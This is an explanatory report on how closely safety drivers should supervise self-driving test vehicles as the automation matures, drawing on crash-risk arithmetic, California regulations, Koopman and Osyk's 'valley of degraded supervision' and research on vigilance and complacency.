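# Should Human Supervision of Automated Test Vehicles Tighten or Relax as the Automation Improves?

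## How automated vehicles are tested under human supervision

An automated test vehicle is a car or truck that drives itself on public roads while its developer is still working on the automation. A person usually sits behind the wheel, watches the vehicle drive and takes over when it goes wrong. Companies call this person a safety driver, a test driver or a safety monitor. This report uses "supervisor" for all three.

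Testing under human supervision is widespread. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, with and without a supervisor in the vehicle, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). In London, Uber and the British developer Wayve opened a taxi service on 3 September 2026 with 15 automated cars and safety drivers on board, according to Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*. Other developers have already removed the supervisor. Nuro, whose automation drives Uber's Lucid robotaxis, began testing them with an empty driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat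 empty* (2026).

Developers have to decide how closely to supervise an automated vehicle as it improves, from its first supervised test until it drives without a safety driver. Some safety engineers think that steadily relaxing supervision, as common sense suggests, is dangerous for much of that period.

### Why unfinished automation goes onto public roads

Developers can test automated vehicles in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses all three. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the company tests on public roads because doing so yields some of the most direct measures of how the vehicle performs within its operating domain. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer designs the automation. A shuttle designed for dry suburban streets in daylight leaves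 its operating domain when it starts to snow.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, by the technology writer Brad Templeton (2018), reviews the alternatives to supervised road testing and finds none of them sufficient. Test tracks quickly reach their limits. Simulators can pose unusual traffic situations, but in 2018 they reproduced radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) badly, although better simulators may since have weakened this objection. A developer can also record a human driving a car with the full set of sensors, then feed the recordings to the automation and look for places where it would have chosen differently. But the comparison ends at the first real difference, because if the software would have braked and the human did not, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Templeton's last argument, which does not depend on how good simulators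 are, is that nobody will trust a vehicle without a good record on the road, and someone has to supervise the vehicle while it earns that record.

Regulators' permits follow the same sequence. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), California first allows testing under the constant supervision of a safety driver in the vehicle, then testing with remote supervision only, and finally deployment. Sweden also requires a safety driver but lets that person sit outside the vehicle, according to *Mutual Benefit* (2024).

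### What the supervisor does

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as a properly licensed person in the driver's seat who monitors the driving environment, supervises the vehicle and its automation, and can take over immediately at any time. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists three things to monitor: events around the vehicle, the response of its steering and brakes, and the way the automation reacts to its surroundings. Ordinary drivers already monitor the first two, but the third is new to them and awkward. A driver who brakes for a cyclist knows that she has seen him, whereas a supervisor has to work out whether the car has detected him, often only from how it moves.

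Suppose the car approaches a crossing where a woman with a pushchair is about to step off the kerb. The supervisor sees her and notices that the car is not slowing. He must judge whether it will brake late but adequately, or not at all. Taking over too soon would lose the developer a test result, but waiting too long may lead to a crash. He brakes, makes sure the situation is safe, and reports what happened so that engineers can look for the cause. Then he hands control back and keeps watching, perhaps for hours.

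Waymo calls its supervisors "autonomous specialists". Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues explain in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that a specialist's mission may be to make maps, test the vehicle's durability or try out new hardware or software, and that it may include stretches of manual driving. While the automation drives, the specialist does not navigate, plan the path or steer. Some developers put two people in the car. Templeton writes that one usually sits at the wheel and watches the road constantly, while the other mostly monitors the software but looks up often, and can cover for a few seconds when the first needs to shift in the seat or look away. He adds that having company makes the work less boring.

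In everyday talk, people confuse automation failures with disengagements. An automation failure is an event in which the automation would cause a crash if nobody corrected it, such as when the car begins a left turn across the path of an oncoming motorcycle. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, whether the supervisor or the system starts it. A supervisor who takes the wheel to get around a parked delivery van causes a disengagement even if there was no risk of a crash. If the supervisor never notices a failure, the car can crash without a disengagement beforehand.

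California counted disengagements for years. Its former rule, quoted in *Mutual Benefit*, covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". The rule did not define "immediate" or "safe operation". The 2026 rules dropped the count because, the DMV explained, it included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Developers must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the automation from driving reliably. This is closer to a count of automation failures, but the two still differ because a sensor can break down on an empty road with nothing to hit.

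A supervisor's task depends on the software version's failure profile, which is the kinds of failures it produces, how often each occurs, and how much warning each gives. One version may drift towards parked cars several times a day, slowly enough for anyone to notice. In the next version, the only remaining fault may be a failure to detect pedestrians who cross dark roads away from a crossing, which occurs once in several months and leaves the supervisor a second or two to act. Reported frequencies vary widely. Templeton cited reports that Uber's cars needed real help every 13 miles and that Google's had once needed it every 80,000.

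### Test vehicles, consumer cars and supervision rigour

Many drivers of ordinary cars now do something similar. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the division between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for road testing. Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a Level 2 feature controls speed and steering while the human driver supervises it and must be able to intervene. From Level 3 upwards, developers intend the automation to perform the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no human help within its operating domain.

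The SAE levels describe what the developer aims to build, and are little guide to how well the vehicle drives today. Favaro and colleagues point out that under the standard, a Level 4 system remains Level 4 while a specialist monitors it during testing. The specialist is there because the system is unfinished, whereas even a finished Level 2 car is designed to be supervised by its driver.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a prominent consumer example, is classed as a high level of partial automation that still requires ongoing human supervision in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study with 17 of its drivers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) compared Tesla's instructions to owners who tried an early version with California's description of test drivers and found the two roles alike. Tesla told these owners to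 keep their hands on the wheel, pay constant attention and avoid complacency, the tendency to check a machine less because it has been reliable so far.

Owners and test supervisors differ more than their tasks do. An owner is trying to get somewhere, has no professional training as a supervisor, and has no employer limiting the length of the shift. Findings about owners therefore apply to test supervisors only after accounting for differences in selection, training and oversight. Those differences may not have a large effect, and a short briefing may not be enough training to matter. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees from outside the project use an early freeway system after two hours of training. The employees knew the company was monitoring them, but Favaro and colleagues report that all of them had shown clear inattention by the end.

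Supervision rigour is the effort a developer puts into improving supervision, including crew size, shift limits, attention monitoring, selection and training. Waymo's framework, which focuses on fatigue, contains twenty countermeasures under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting of fatigue, real-time vigilance checks, extra engagement for the supervisor during the drive, and adaptive scheduling. SAE also has guidance for road testing, called J3018. Templeton expected cameras that track the supervisor's gaze to become common, and also considered an independent collision alarm, but cautioned that people may look away because they trust the alarm to beep.

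### The case for relaxing, and the case against

A hundred test vehicles with crews of two need two hundred people on every shift, so recruitment and wages limit the size of the fleet and how many miles of driving the developer can learn from. MIT modelling reported by Automotive Testing Technology International shows the appeal of using fewer people per vehicle. With 30% of the cars on the road automated and cooperating with each other, one remote supervisor for every 47 automated vehicles could cover 99.9999% of merging cases. Without cooperation, coverage at that ratio fell below 99%, which the team judged unacceptable. The model covered only merging and does not provide a staffing rule for test vehicles.

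There is also a reasonable safety argument for relaxing supervision. If supervisors miss a constant share of failures, then a vehicle that fails a tenth as often will have a tenth as many crashes from missed failures. The developer could then remove the second crew member, miss a somewhat larger share of failures, and still operate more safely than before. Permit rules reflect a milder form of this reasoning. Under California's 2026 framework, companies start with safety drivers, and light vehicles must log 50,000 test miles before the next phase (500,000 for heavy trucks), as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports.

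Templeton defended supervised testing in general by comparing it to the familiar practice of driving instruction. Unskilled teenagers can learn only the basics in a car park, so society lets them onto public roads beside an instructor, who often has a second brake pedal. A test vehicle's supervisor does much the same job, but the benefit is larger because a software correction permanently reaches every car in the fleet, while a lesson teaches only one driver. Templeton grants that the testing puts the public at risk, and that developers with billions to spend can afford safer alternatives where these exist. He would accept the level of risk posed by pizza delivery, which means that the vehicle and supervisor together should crash no more often than an ordinary person in an ordinary car.

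People walking or cycling past an automated test vehicle have not agreed to take part in the test, unlike its passengers. *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?* (Steinke, 2026) makes this point about driverless cars, but it applies to supervised ones too. Since asking everyone on a street for consent is impractical, Steinke wants independent oversight and meaningful public input, as in research with human subjects. The pizza standard meets part of the objection, because people cannot opt out of sharing the road with delivery drivers either. However, it does so only if someone has established the supervised crash rate, meaning crashes per million miles of vehicle and supervisor taken together, which is hard to do. Templeton puts human drivers at roughly one police-reported accident in 500,000 miles and one death in 80 million. At those rates, the 9 million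 miles that all permit holders drove in California in a year would produce about 18 reported accidents a year and one death every nine years. That is too little driving to show whether a test programme's death rate is as low as that of ordinary driving, so the argument has to rest partly on how well supervisors do their job.

A learner's frequent mistakes keep a driving instructor alert, and the lessons are soon over. Supervising a test vehicle is harder, Templeton writes, because it takes so long and because a better car makes constant attention more difficult. He wondered whether there might be a "valley of danger". Drivers cope with ordinary cruise control because they have to intervene every few miles, and a nearly perfect vehicle hardly needs them at all, but a merely good one might lull even professionals into inattention. He suggested that Uber's cars may have been in that valley in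 2018, when one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

A year later, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk built an argument on the same suspicion in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They hold that people supervise less reliably as failures become rarer, so it becomes harder for a supervisor to assure safety as the automation matures. They conclude that supervision should become stricter while the automation passes from immature to moderately mature, and can relax only once the vehicle on its own is nearly as safe as a human driver, late in the five stages of maturity that they distinguish.

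Developers are asked for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the testing is acceptably safe in its stated setting. It has to establish that the supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time, that the supervisor handles failures adequately, and that the failure profile is one that people can effectively supervise. An alert supervisor may still handle a failure badly, for example by braking when only steering would have helped. The failure profile depends on the software, so releasing a better version can make a previously adequate supervision arrangement inadequate. A car that drifts towards parked cars every day keeps its supervisor busy, but once only a single rare fault is left, testing may require a second person, shorter shifts or closer monitoring of where the supervisor is looking.

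## How automation failures and supervisor misses combine into crash risk

When a fault in the automation leads to a crash during supervised testing, two things have gone wrong. The automation failed, and the supervisor did not correct it in time. Koopman and Osyk therefore treat the vehicle and its supervisor as one system, and multiply the rate at which the automation fails by the rate at which the supervisor fails to rescue the situation. Supervisors also cause a few crashes of their own, by taking over when the automation was coping. With those included, the model is:

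supervised crash rate = f × m + w

Here f is the failure rate, in automation failures per million miles. The miss rate m is the share of those failures that the supervisor corrects too late, wrongly or not at all, and w is the number of crashes per million miles caused by needless interventions. If the automation fails 100 times in a million miles and the supervisor misses a tenth of the failures, the vehicle has ten crashes per million miles, plus w. While the automation still fails often, w makes little difference, so we discuss it last.

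Crash risk is the automation's failure rate, f, multiplied by the supervisor's miss rate, m. This follows from defining every missed automation failure as a crash, but evidence is needed to establish how m changes as f falls.

The m in the formula should be the supervisor's miss rate for hazards the car has also missed, which can be much higher than the supervisor's overall miss rate. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on people and AI systems checking for hazards together, points out that the pair fails only when both miss the same hazard, so the benefit of having two depends on their errors being weakly correlated. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 6% of the hazards. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, the figure is 20% and the assistant has added nothing.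 On the road, darkness and rain impair both cameras and human vision, so a supervisor might overlook 1% of pedestrians on an ordinary shift but 30% of those the car has failed to detect.

### Five stages of maturity and the valley between them

Koopman and Osyk describe how the supervisor's situation changes over five stages. At the start, the automation hardly works and may try to leave the road every few seconds. A supervisor faced with such a vehicle should stop the test and ask for more development. They assume nobody would take it onto public roads.

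In stage two, the automation fails moderately often but behaves well, or at least harmlessly, most of the time. The supervisor expects trouble within seconds or minutes, so he is likely to stay attentive. The main risks are that he chooses or carries out the wrong response, and that he eventually tires.

Koopman and Osyk consider stage three, when failures become infrequent, perhaps the hardest for road testing. The supervisor may lose focus and then respond late, or wrongly because he no longer has a clear picture of the traffic. The automation still fails often enough to be dangerous without him. They call this the "valley of degraded supervision".

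By stage four the automation is almost safe enough on its own and detects most of its own failures, so it can prompt the supervisor to take over. Even a fairly disengaged supervisor may then be good enough, if the prompt comes early enough for them to work out what is happening. In stage five the automation is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong. Koopman and Osyk admit that it is hard to know how to evaluate a supervisor who is not expected to do anything.

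In this account, supervisors probably become less reliable all the way from the first stage to the last. Safety recovers on the far side of the "valley" because there are fewer and fewer automation failures for them to miss, although the word may suggest that supervision recovers too.

Koopman and Osyk illustrate the stages with two hypothetical curves, one for a programme whose supervisors perform comparatively well and one for a programme whose supervisors perform worse. The test vehicle and its supervisor stay safe enough in the first programme, but in the second they pass through a valley where they are less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves show that such a valley is possible and what it would look like. They do not show whether any real programme has passed through one, or at what failure rate it would begin.

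### When a better vehicle makes testing more dangerous

Whether a valley exists depends on a comparison of two ratios. Suppose a new software version lowers the failure rate from f₁ to f₂ while the miss rate rises from m₁ to m₂. Crashes from missed failures go from f₁ × m₁ to f₂ × m₂, and they increase only if

m₂ / m₁ > f₁ / f₂

If the new version fails a tenth as often as the old one, testing becomes more dangerous only if supervisors become more than ten times as likely to miss a failure. If they become three times as likely to miss one, crashes fall by 70%.

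Economists' concept of elasticity expresses the same condition for gradual change. The elasticity of m with respect to f, ε, is the percentage change in the miss rate associated with a 1% change in the failure rate. Differentiating the crash rate, f × m, with respect to f gives m × (1 + ε). Since f falls as the automation improves, the crash rate rises exactly when this derivative is negative, which means ε is below −1. If ε is −0.5, for example, the miss rate rises as the automation improves, but the crash rate still falls.

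Because m is the share of failures that supervisors miss, it never exceeds 1, and the crash rate from failures never exceeds f. If a programme starts with two such crashes per million miles, its rate cannot exceed that starting level once f has dropped below two, even if the supervisor misses every failure. The valley therefore ends if the automation improves enough.

The 100% ceiling on the miss rate also limits which programmes can have a valley. If supervisors miss 20% of failures at the outset, their miss rate can rise fivefold at most, so a tenfold cut in failures is bound to make testing safer. Crashes can rise sharply only where early supervision was close to perfect. A programme with poor supervision from the start begins with a high crash rate and improves from there.

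### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer keeps its supervision the same, with the same crew, shifts and training, while its software improves in tenfold steps from 1,000 failures per million miles to one. A supervisor who covers 200 miles a shift meets a failure about once a working week at first, then about once every ten weeks, every two years and finally every twenty years. The developer wants no more than two crashes per million miles.

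| Failures per million miles | Miss rate | Crashes per million miles | Miss rate permitted by the target | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.2% | none |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 2% | fivefold |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 20% | two and a half fold |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | any | none |

In the first step the failure rate falls tenfold but the miss rate rises fiftyfold, so crashes rise fivefold. After that the miss rate grows more slowly than the failure rate falls, and crashes drop to five and then to one. The elasticity of the miss rate with respect to the failure rate is about −1.7 over the first step, −0.7 over the second and −0.3 over the third. Testing becomes more dangerous only when the elasticity is below −1, which happens only in the first step. Even so, the vehicle with ten failures per million miles is more dangerous to test than the one with a thousand.

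A target of two matches Templeton's rough figure for human drivers' police-reported accidents. The comparison is lenient because his figure includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and a test vehicle will have some of those in addition to the crashes caused by its own failures.

"Stricter supervision" could mean two things, and the answer in the table differs between them. The first is that the supervisor's results have to be better. The permitted miss rate is the target divided by f, so it rises as f falls. The supervisor has to catch 499 failures in 500 at the start, then 49 in 50, then four in five, and finally none. By that measure, the standard relaxes with every improvement in the software, as common sense suggests.

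But a developer controls the miss rate only indirectly, through the rigour of supervision, so what matters is how far the present arrangements fall short of the target. At 1,000 failures they are just adequate. At 100 failures they would miss 10% when only 2% is acceptable, so the developer must cut misses by a factor of five, for example with a second crew member or shorter shifts. At ten failures the required cut is a factor of two and a half, and at one failure the extra measures are unnecessary. As failures become rarer, supervision rigour therefore has to rise and then fall, even though the permitted miss rate rises throughout. The fact that a better vehicle can tolerate more misses does not refute Koopman and Osyk's recommendation, which is about rigour.

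The elasticity condition also determines how rigorous supervision must be. As the automation's failure rate f falls, f × m stays at the target only if the supervisor's miss rate m rises in inverse proportion, which is an elasticity of −1. If m would rise faster than that under unchanged arrangements, the developer has to make supervision more rigorous, and if it would rise more slowly, the developer can relax it.

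### What the improvement costs

A fivefold reduction in misses does not necessarily take twice as much work as a 2.5-fold one. Cutting a careful crew's miss rate from 10% to 2% may take one more observer, while cutting a bored crew's from 50% to 20% may take a different kind of job. Work on incentives suggests that the harder part could come later than the table implies.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) studied people who check an AI system's output, such as image labels. The final answer is wrong with probability p × (1 − q), where p is the chance that the AI errs and q is the chance that the checker notices and corrects the error. This is the same product as f × m. An employer who cannot observe a checker's effort can pay by the number of correct final answers. However, effort changes the result only when there is an error to catch, so as errors become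 rare, a lazy checker earns almost as much as a careful one. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to correct answers, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate payment rules based on accuracy slow this growth, but the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

Yin and colleagues' theorem holds effort fixed, but a test programme with a crash target can accept less effort as the automation improves. Needing less effort lowers the bonus required to motivate the supervisor, while rarer failures raise it. In the simple functions Yin and colleagues use for illustration, detection is proportional to effort and the cost of effort grows with its square. If the target is two crashes per million miles and the vehicle has f failures over that distance, the effort needed is 1 − 2/f, and the bonus that would induce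 it is proportional to (1 − 2/f)/f. The bonus grows about tenfold as failures fall from 1,000 to 100 per million miles. It is about 80 times its original size at ten failures and peaks at 125 times at four, before dropping to zero at two. The effort needed therefore falls throughout, but the bonus keeps rising until the failure rate is only twice the level at which no supervisor is needed.

These multiples are unsuitable for budgeting because supervisors in test vehicles usually earn a wage rather than a bonus for each failure caught, and a cabin camera lets the employer observe at least part of their effort. Yin and colleagues also propose planting deliberate errors for checkers to find, which makes the reward for attention independent of p, though doing this on the road would take some care. Still, the calculation shows that the permitted miss rate is a poor guide to the cost of achieving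 it.

The result generalises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that organisations facing this cost may rationally delay the better system, drop the human and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. In the table, a developer could likewise meet his target by staying with software that fails 1,000 times per million miles, which would be safe but would defeat the purpose of testing. Bastani and Cachon also found that oversight costs less when people can tell in advance where the system is likely to fail. A test vehicle with a known weakness at unprotected left turns therefore costs less to supervise than one with the same number of failures scattered at random.

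### A flatter curve

The conclusion that supervision must tighten depends on the large first increase in the invented miss rates. Suppose instead that the miss rate rises fivefold each time the failure rate falls tenfold, from 0.2% to 1%, 5% and 25%. By the end, supervisors miss failures 125 times as often as at the start, but crashes per million miles fall from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. At 100 failures per million miles, the target allows a miss rate of 2% and supervisors miss only 1% under the existing arrangements, so the developer could begin to relax supervision at once.

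Koopman and Osyk's recommendation therefore depends on the miss rate growing by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks, at some point as the automation improves. Showing that people watch reliable machines badly is not enough, because that is true on both curves. The next section covers experiments on attention, which give evidence about how steep the real curve is.

The miss rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to attention. A vehicle might have 990 slow, obvious failures per million miles, of which the supervisor misses 0.1%, and ten sudden ones, of which he misses 10%. He misses about two failures in all, or 0.2%. If engineers then eliminate 900 of the slow failures and he remains as good at catching each kind, he misses about 1.1 of the remaining 100. His miss rate has risen more than fivefold, while crashes have nearly halved. Removing failures can never add crashes as long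 as his chance of missing each kind stays the same. A valley can occur only if he gets worse at catching the same kind of failure or the new software introduces failures that are harder to catch.

New software may well do so. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make a related point about automatic safety subsystems, simpler devices that can, for instance, stop a vehicle safely when its main software errs. A significant update or a move to different roads changes how likely the failures are that the subsystem can handle, and how likely those are that it cannot. The same must apply to a human supervisor, even one who has not changed.

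The valley can also arise without boredom. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who sets up projects, lets an AI system attempt them, and then decides how long to review each result. The chance that a finished project is still wrong is again the AI's chance of error multiplied by the worker's chance of failing to correct it. The worker has a fixed number of hours, so shorter reviews leave time for more projects. Qi and Wang prove that a worker who judges the AI accurately completes more successful projects as it improves. A worker who overrates the AI shortens reviews too much and, over some range, completes fewer successful projects as the AI improves.

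Accurate beliefs may not be enough for test programmes to avoid the valley, because Qi and Wang count successful projects, whereas the public cares about crashes per mile. If the fixed preparation time in their formula is one unit, for instance, the share of projects that end up wrong rises from about 32% when the AI contributes nothing to 50% at the point where the worker stops reviewing altogether, and falls only after that. Over the whole rising stretch the elasticity is below −1, even though the worker has made no mistake. He is trading quality for quantity because quantity earns his reward.

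A developer can cover more miles by moving the second crew member into another car, whereas a supervisor cannot cover more by looking away from the road. A developer who judges his software perfectly and wants as much test driving as possible from a limited staff could therefore put his programme into the valley even if every supervisor stays alert. If he also overrates the software, he will cut crews further. Qi and Wang argue that such misjudgements tend to last, partly because new versions arrive faster than people can learn how good the old ones were. This is common in fleets that receive regular updates.

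### More miles

So far this section has covered crashes per mile, but test programmes also drive more miles as they grow. Waymo had driven over 10 million test miles by November 2018, after about a decade of development, according to its paper *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018). Zhao and colleagues report that the total had passed 20 million by 2020.

Suppose the invented developer drives 1 million miles a year at the first failure rate in the table, then 3 million, 10 million and 30 million at the next three rates. With the steep miss rates, there are 2, 30, 50 and 30 crashes a year. The worst year now comes at ten failures per million miles rather than a hundred, although the risk per mile has fallen to half its peak by then. With the flatter miss rates, there are 2, 3, 5 and 7.5 crashes a year, so the yearly number rises even though there is no valley and the risk per mile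 falls at each stage.

Whether to limit crashes per year or crashes per mile depends on what the miles replace. A robotaxi carrying a paying passenger may replace a trip that somebody would have driven anyway, so the fair comparison is with a human driver's crash rate per mile. A test car circling a neighbourhood to gather experience adds traffic, and the people who live there bear all of the added risk. If the developer promised them no more than two crashes a year, its supervisors could never stop working. At one failure per million miles and 30 million miles a year, they could miss at most 6.7% of failures, whereas the per-mile target would allow them to miss every one.

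### When the supervisor causes the crash

On 19 October 2018 a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A car on the left began to move into the minivan's lane to get around a box truck that was blocking two lanes. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The two vehicles collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

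Waymo said that its system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and that in simulation it would have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. Waymo ran that simulation itself, and the result favored the company. If the simulation is right, the automation did not fail, and the crash falls under w. Statistics can easily miss such crashes. Waymo correctly ticked "conventional mode" on the collision report because a person was driving by then, so a count of crashes in self-driving mode would leave this one out, although it would not have happened in that form without supervised testing.

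The supervisor learns little from most needless interventions. Once he has braked, he cannot see whether the car would have braked on its own, so he may keep believing that he prevented a crash unless engineers replay the event.

Suppose supervisors take over needlessly 200 times per million miles, and one such takeover in a thousand causes a crash. Then w, the number of crashes they cause per million miles, is 0.2. At 1,000 failures per million miles, this raises the crash rate in the table from 2 to 2.2, which hardly matters. At one failure per million miles, where the supervisor in the steep example catches nothing, it raises the rate from 1 to 1.2, and the vehicle would be safer without him. In general, a supervisor prevents f × (1 − m) crashes per million miles and causes w, so he improves safety only if f × (1 − m) is greater than w. With the flatter miss rates, he would still catch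 75% of failures at one failure per million miles, preventing 0.75 crashes and causing 0.2, so the vehicle would be safer with him.

Tightening supervision can raise w, for instance if the developer tells supervisors to intervene at the first doubt. In the middle of the table, the benefit outweighs that risk. At 100 failures per million miles, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 2% prevents eight crashes, and even if w doubled, it would add only 0.2. At one failure per million miles, vigilance can prevent at most one crash, and supervisors who intervene too readily could cause more than that. The developer would first need to know that f really is that low, which is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

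## How attention changes when failures become rare

A valley of danger appears only if supervisors' miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Psychologists know of three reasons the miss rate might rise. People detect less the longer they have been on watch (the vigilance decrement). They also grow complacent about a machine that has worked well for a while. Finally, they overlook rare things more often than common ones, even when they are searching willingly (the low-prevalence effect).

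Complacency and the low-prevalence effect should get worse as the automation improves. The vigilance decrement will not necessarily get worse, because it depends on how long supervisors have been watching, and a four-hour shift is the same length however good the vehicle is. Even strong evidence that supervisors tire therefore does not show on its own that a better vehicle needs stricter supervision.

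### Time on watch

Research on vigilance goes back to the surveillance problems of the Second World War, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The classic experiment is the clock test, which the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps, and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half-hour.

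For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had 22 young adults spend 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself past other cars stopped at junctions. Participants had to press a button when they saw a car stopped in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the start, and reacting more slowly, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the monitoring difficult and stressful.

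Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes the team's follow-up, which tested why detection declines. Sixty licensed drivers, about 20 years old on average, travelled along a straight, foggy road at a simulated 60 mph. A stopped car came into view every two seconds for half of them and every four seconds for the rest, and stayed visible for a third of a second. The drivers had to report cars that stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, which about one in nineteen did. Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second ten, then levelled off. Over the whole drive, the drop ranged from 6% in the easiest condition to 20% in the hardest, but with only fifteen people in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

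Drivers who saw a car every four seconds had 48 dangerous cars to find per hour, and they caught a larger share of them than drivers who saw a car every two seconds and had 96 to find. The proportion of dangerous cars was the same for both groups, so the second group also had twice as many harmless cars to inspect. Drivers did worse with more cars to inspect, even though they also had more hazards to find per hour. The experiment did not cover the case of an improving test vehicle, where the supervisor has as many cyclists and junctions to watch as before but fewer failures among them.

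The team concluded that monitoring overloads people. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on partially automated driving, warn instead that a monotonous motorway leaves the driver with too little to do. Both may be right about different roads, since people in the foggy simulator had to make a fresh judgement every few seconds, while drivers on an empty motorway make hardly any. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) tracked attention through electrical responses in the brain. Attention fell early in automated driving, when the task seemed undemanding, and again after prolonged driving at any level of automation.

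Supervisors' attention may decline on any long drive, and such a decline raises the miss rate throughout a test programme. If a long watch doubles the misses both at 1,000 failures per million miles and at 100, crashes double in both cases and the ratio between them doesn't change. That is a good reason for short shifts at every stage, but the decline could help create a valley only if it became steeper as failures became rarer. This might happen because a supervisor who takes over every few minutes gets a break from watching, whereas one who takes over once a month does not.

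### Complacency

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment designed to isolate complacency, in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute period, and the participants had to catch those the computer missed. The computer caught 14 of the 16 in every period for some participants and nine in every period for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next.

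People whose computer alternated in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring. The people used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the other group.

When the computer's reliability stayed constant, its level made no measurable difference to how well participants caught faults. Those who had to catch two faults in ten minutes did about as well as those who had to catch seven, even though the failure rate was 71% lower. This counts somewhat against the idea that rarity itself breeds complacency, though with so few people in each subgroup, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that complacency could still cause trouble at reliabilities of 99% or more,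 which they did not test.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The gap in failure detection between constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. This is encouraging, because a supervisor who only watches the automation is closer to that condition than to the one with several tasks. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and over a full shift a supervisor with nothing else to do may start doing something else.

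Frequent software updates might also help by keeping supervisors in something like the alternating condition, but only if the supervisors noticed from the driver's seat that the vehicle's reliability had changed.

In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested rarer failures, with only one automation failure in a half-hour session. In the more complex versions of the task, fewer people noticed the failure if it came in the last ten minutes rather than the first ten. Complacency could explain this result, because the automation had by then worked perfectly for longer, but the vigilance decrement could explain it equally well.

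The kind of error a machine makes also affects how closely people watch it. Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, had 48 people drive through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking that missed threats, worked perfectly or raised false alarms. Drivers whose system was less sensitive to threats stayed more vigilant and coped better when the braking failed in a potentially fatal situation. Greater autonomy made drivers perform worse whether the braking missed threats or raised false alarms.

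Two software versions with the same number of errors can therefore affect their supervisors' attention differently. A car that brakes for shadows is annoying, but its supervisor seldom has to intervene. If a developer makes the software more cautious, it misses fewer pedestrians and brakes more often for nothing. Failures that require intervention become rarer, but the supervisor may miss a larger share of them.

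Most of these participants were not professional monitors, and trained people might do better. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* describes a similar pattern among trained pilots in highly automated cockpits, where monitoring became harder as the automation became more foolproof. Pilots told NASA's Stephen Casner that they had trouble following what the automation was doing, and he said that watching a system perform well is very tiring. These accounts are useful, but they don't include a miss rate.

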